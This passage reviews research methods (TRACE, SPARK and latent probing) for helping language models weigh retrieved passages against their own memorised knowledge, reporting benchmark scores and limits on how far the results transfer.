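Huang, Sun and colleagues exclude questions that neither source can answer, so TRACE does not teach a model to decline. On ExplainPE, a medical question set with mostly irrelevant passages, Qwen scored 69.1% with TRACE, compared with 64.5% from memory before training and 66.6% after supervised fine-tuning. On HotpotQA, TRACE did worse than a rival method. They do not establish that training left out these datasets, so the scores are weak evidence of transfer to new fields.

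### SPARK adjusts memory while the model stays frozen

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, leave the model's weights unchanged and add a small control to each feed-forward layer. Researchers often regard these layers as a main store of a transformer's factual knowledge. The control multiplies the layer's output by α:

α = 2 × σ(w·h + b)

new state = h + α × FFN(h)

Here h is the model's current hidden state, FFN is the feed-forward layer, and w and b are the only weights that training changes. The function σ gives a number between 0 and 1, so α can turn the layer off, leave it unchanged (when α is 1) or nearly double its effect. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers in the required format. Each training example pairs a correct memory with a misleading passage or a wrong memory with a correct passage.

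The controls add only 0.0016% to the number of weights in Llama 3.1 8B. They do little harm to general ability. Qwen3-8B scored 74.8% on MMLU without them and 74.7% with them.

SPARK's benefit is narrower than its design suggests, because it helped Qwen3-8B resist wrong passages but did not help it use correct ones when its memory was wrong. The model's average F1 over six general question sets rose from 40.5 to 52.0 when its memory was right and the passage wrong, but stayed at 66.1 when its memory was wrong and the passage right.

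Li and colleagues tested transfer by training on general question sets and evaluating on ConFiQA. Qwen3-8B's scores rose from 18.5–27.2% before training to 21.1–30.3% after, depending on the kind of question. The gains are hard to interpret because *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports 50.2–64.2% for the same untuned model on the same three parts of the benchmark. The two studies may have used different prompts or counted different answers as correct.

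*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses latent probing, a more direct approach to ignored documents. It reports that a model's hidden states differ depending on whether a statement agrees with the model's memory. A probe, or small classifier, is trained on pairs of original and altered facts to detect this difference. Software then marks the conflicting statements in a passage, and further tuning makes the model give them more attention. On ConFiQA's simple questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the altered passage's answer 91.7% of the time, up from 49.0%. The probe also worked on retrieval data, but it detects only disagreement, not which source is right. The method could help a model that remembers a screening age of 50 accept the current guideline, but it could equally lead a model that remembers 45 to accept the 2016 guideline.
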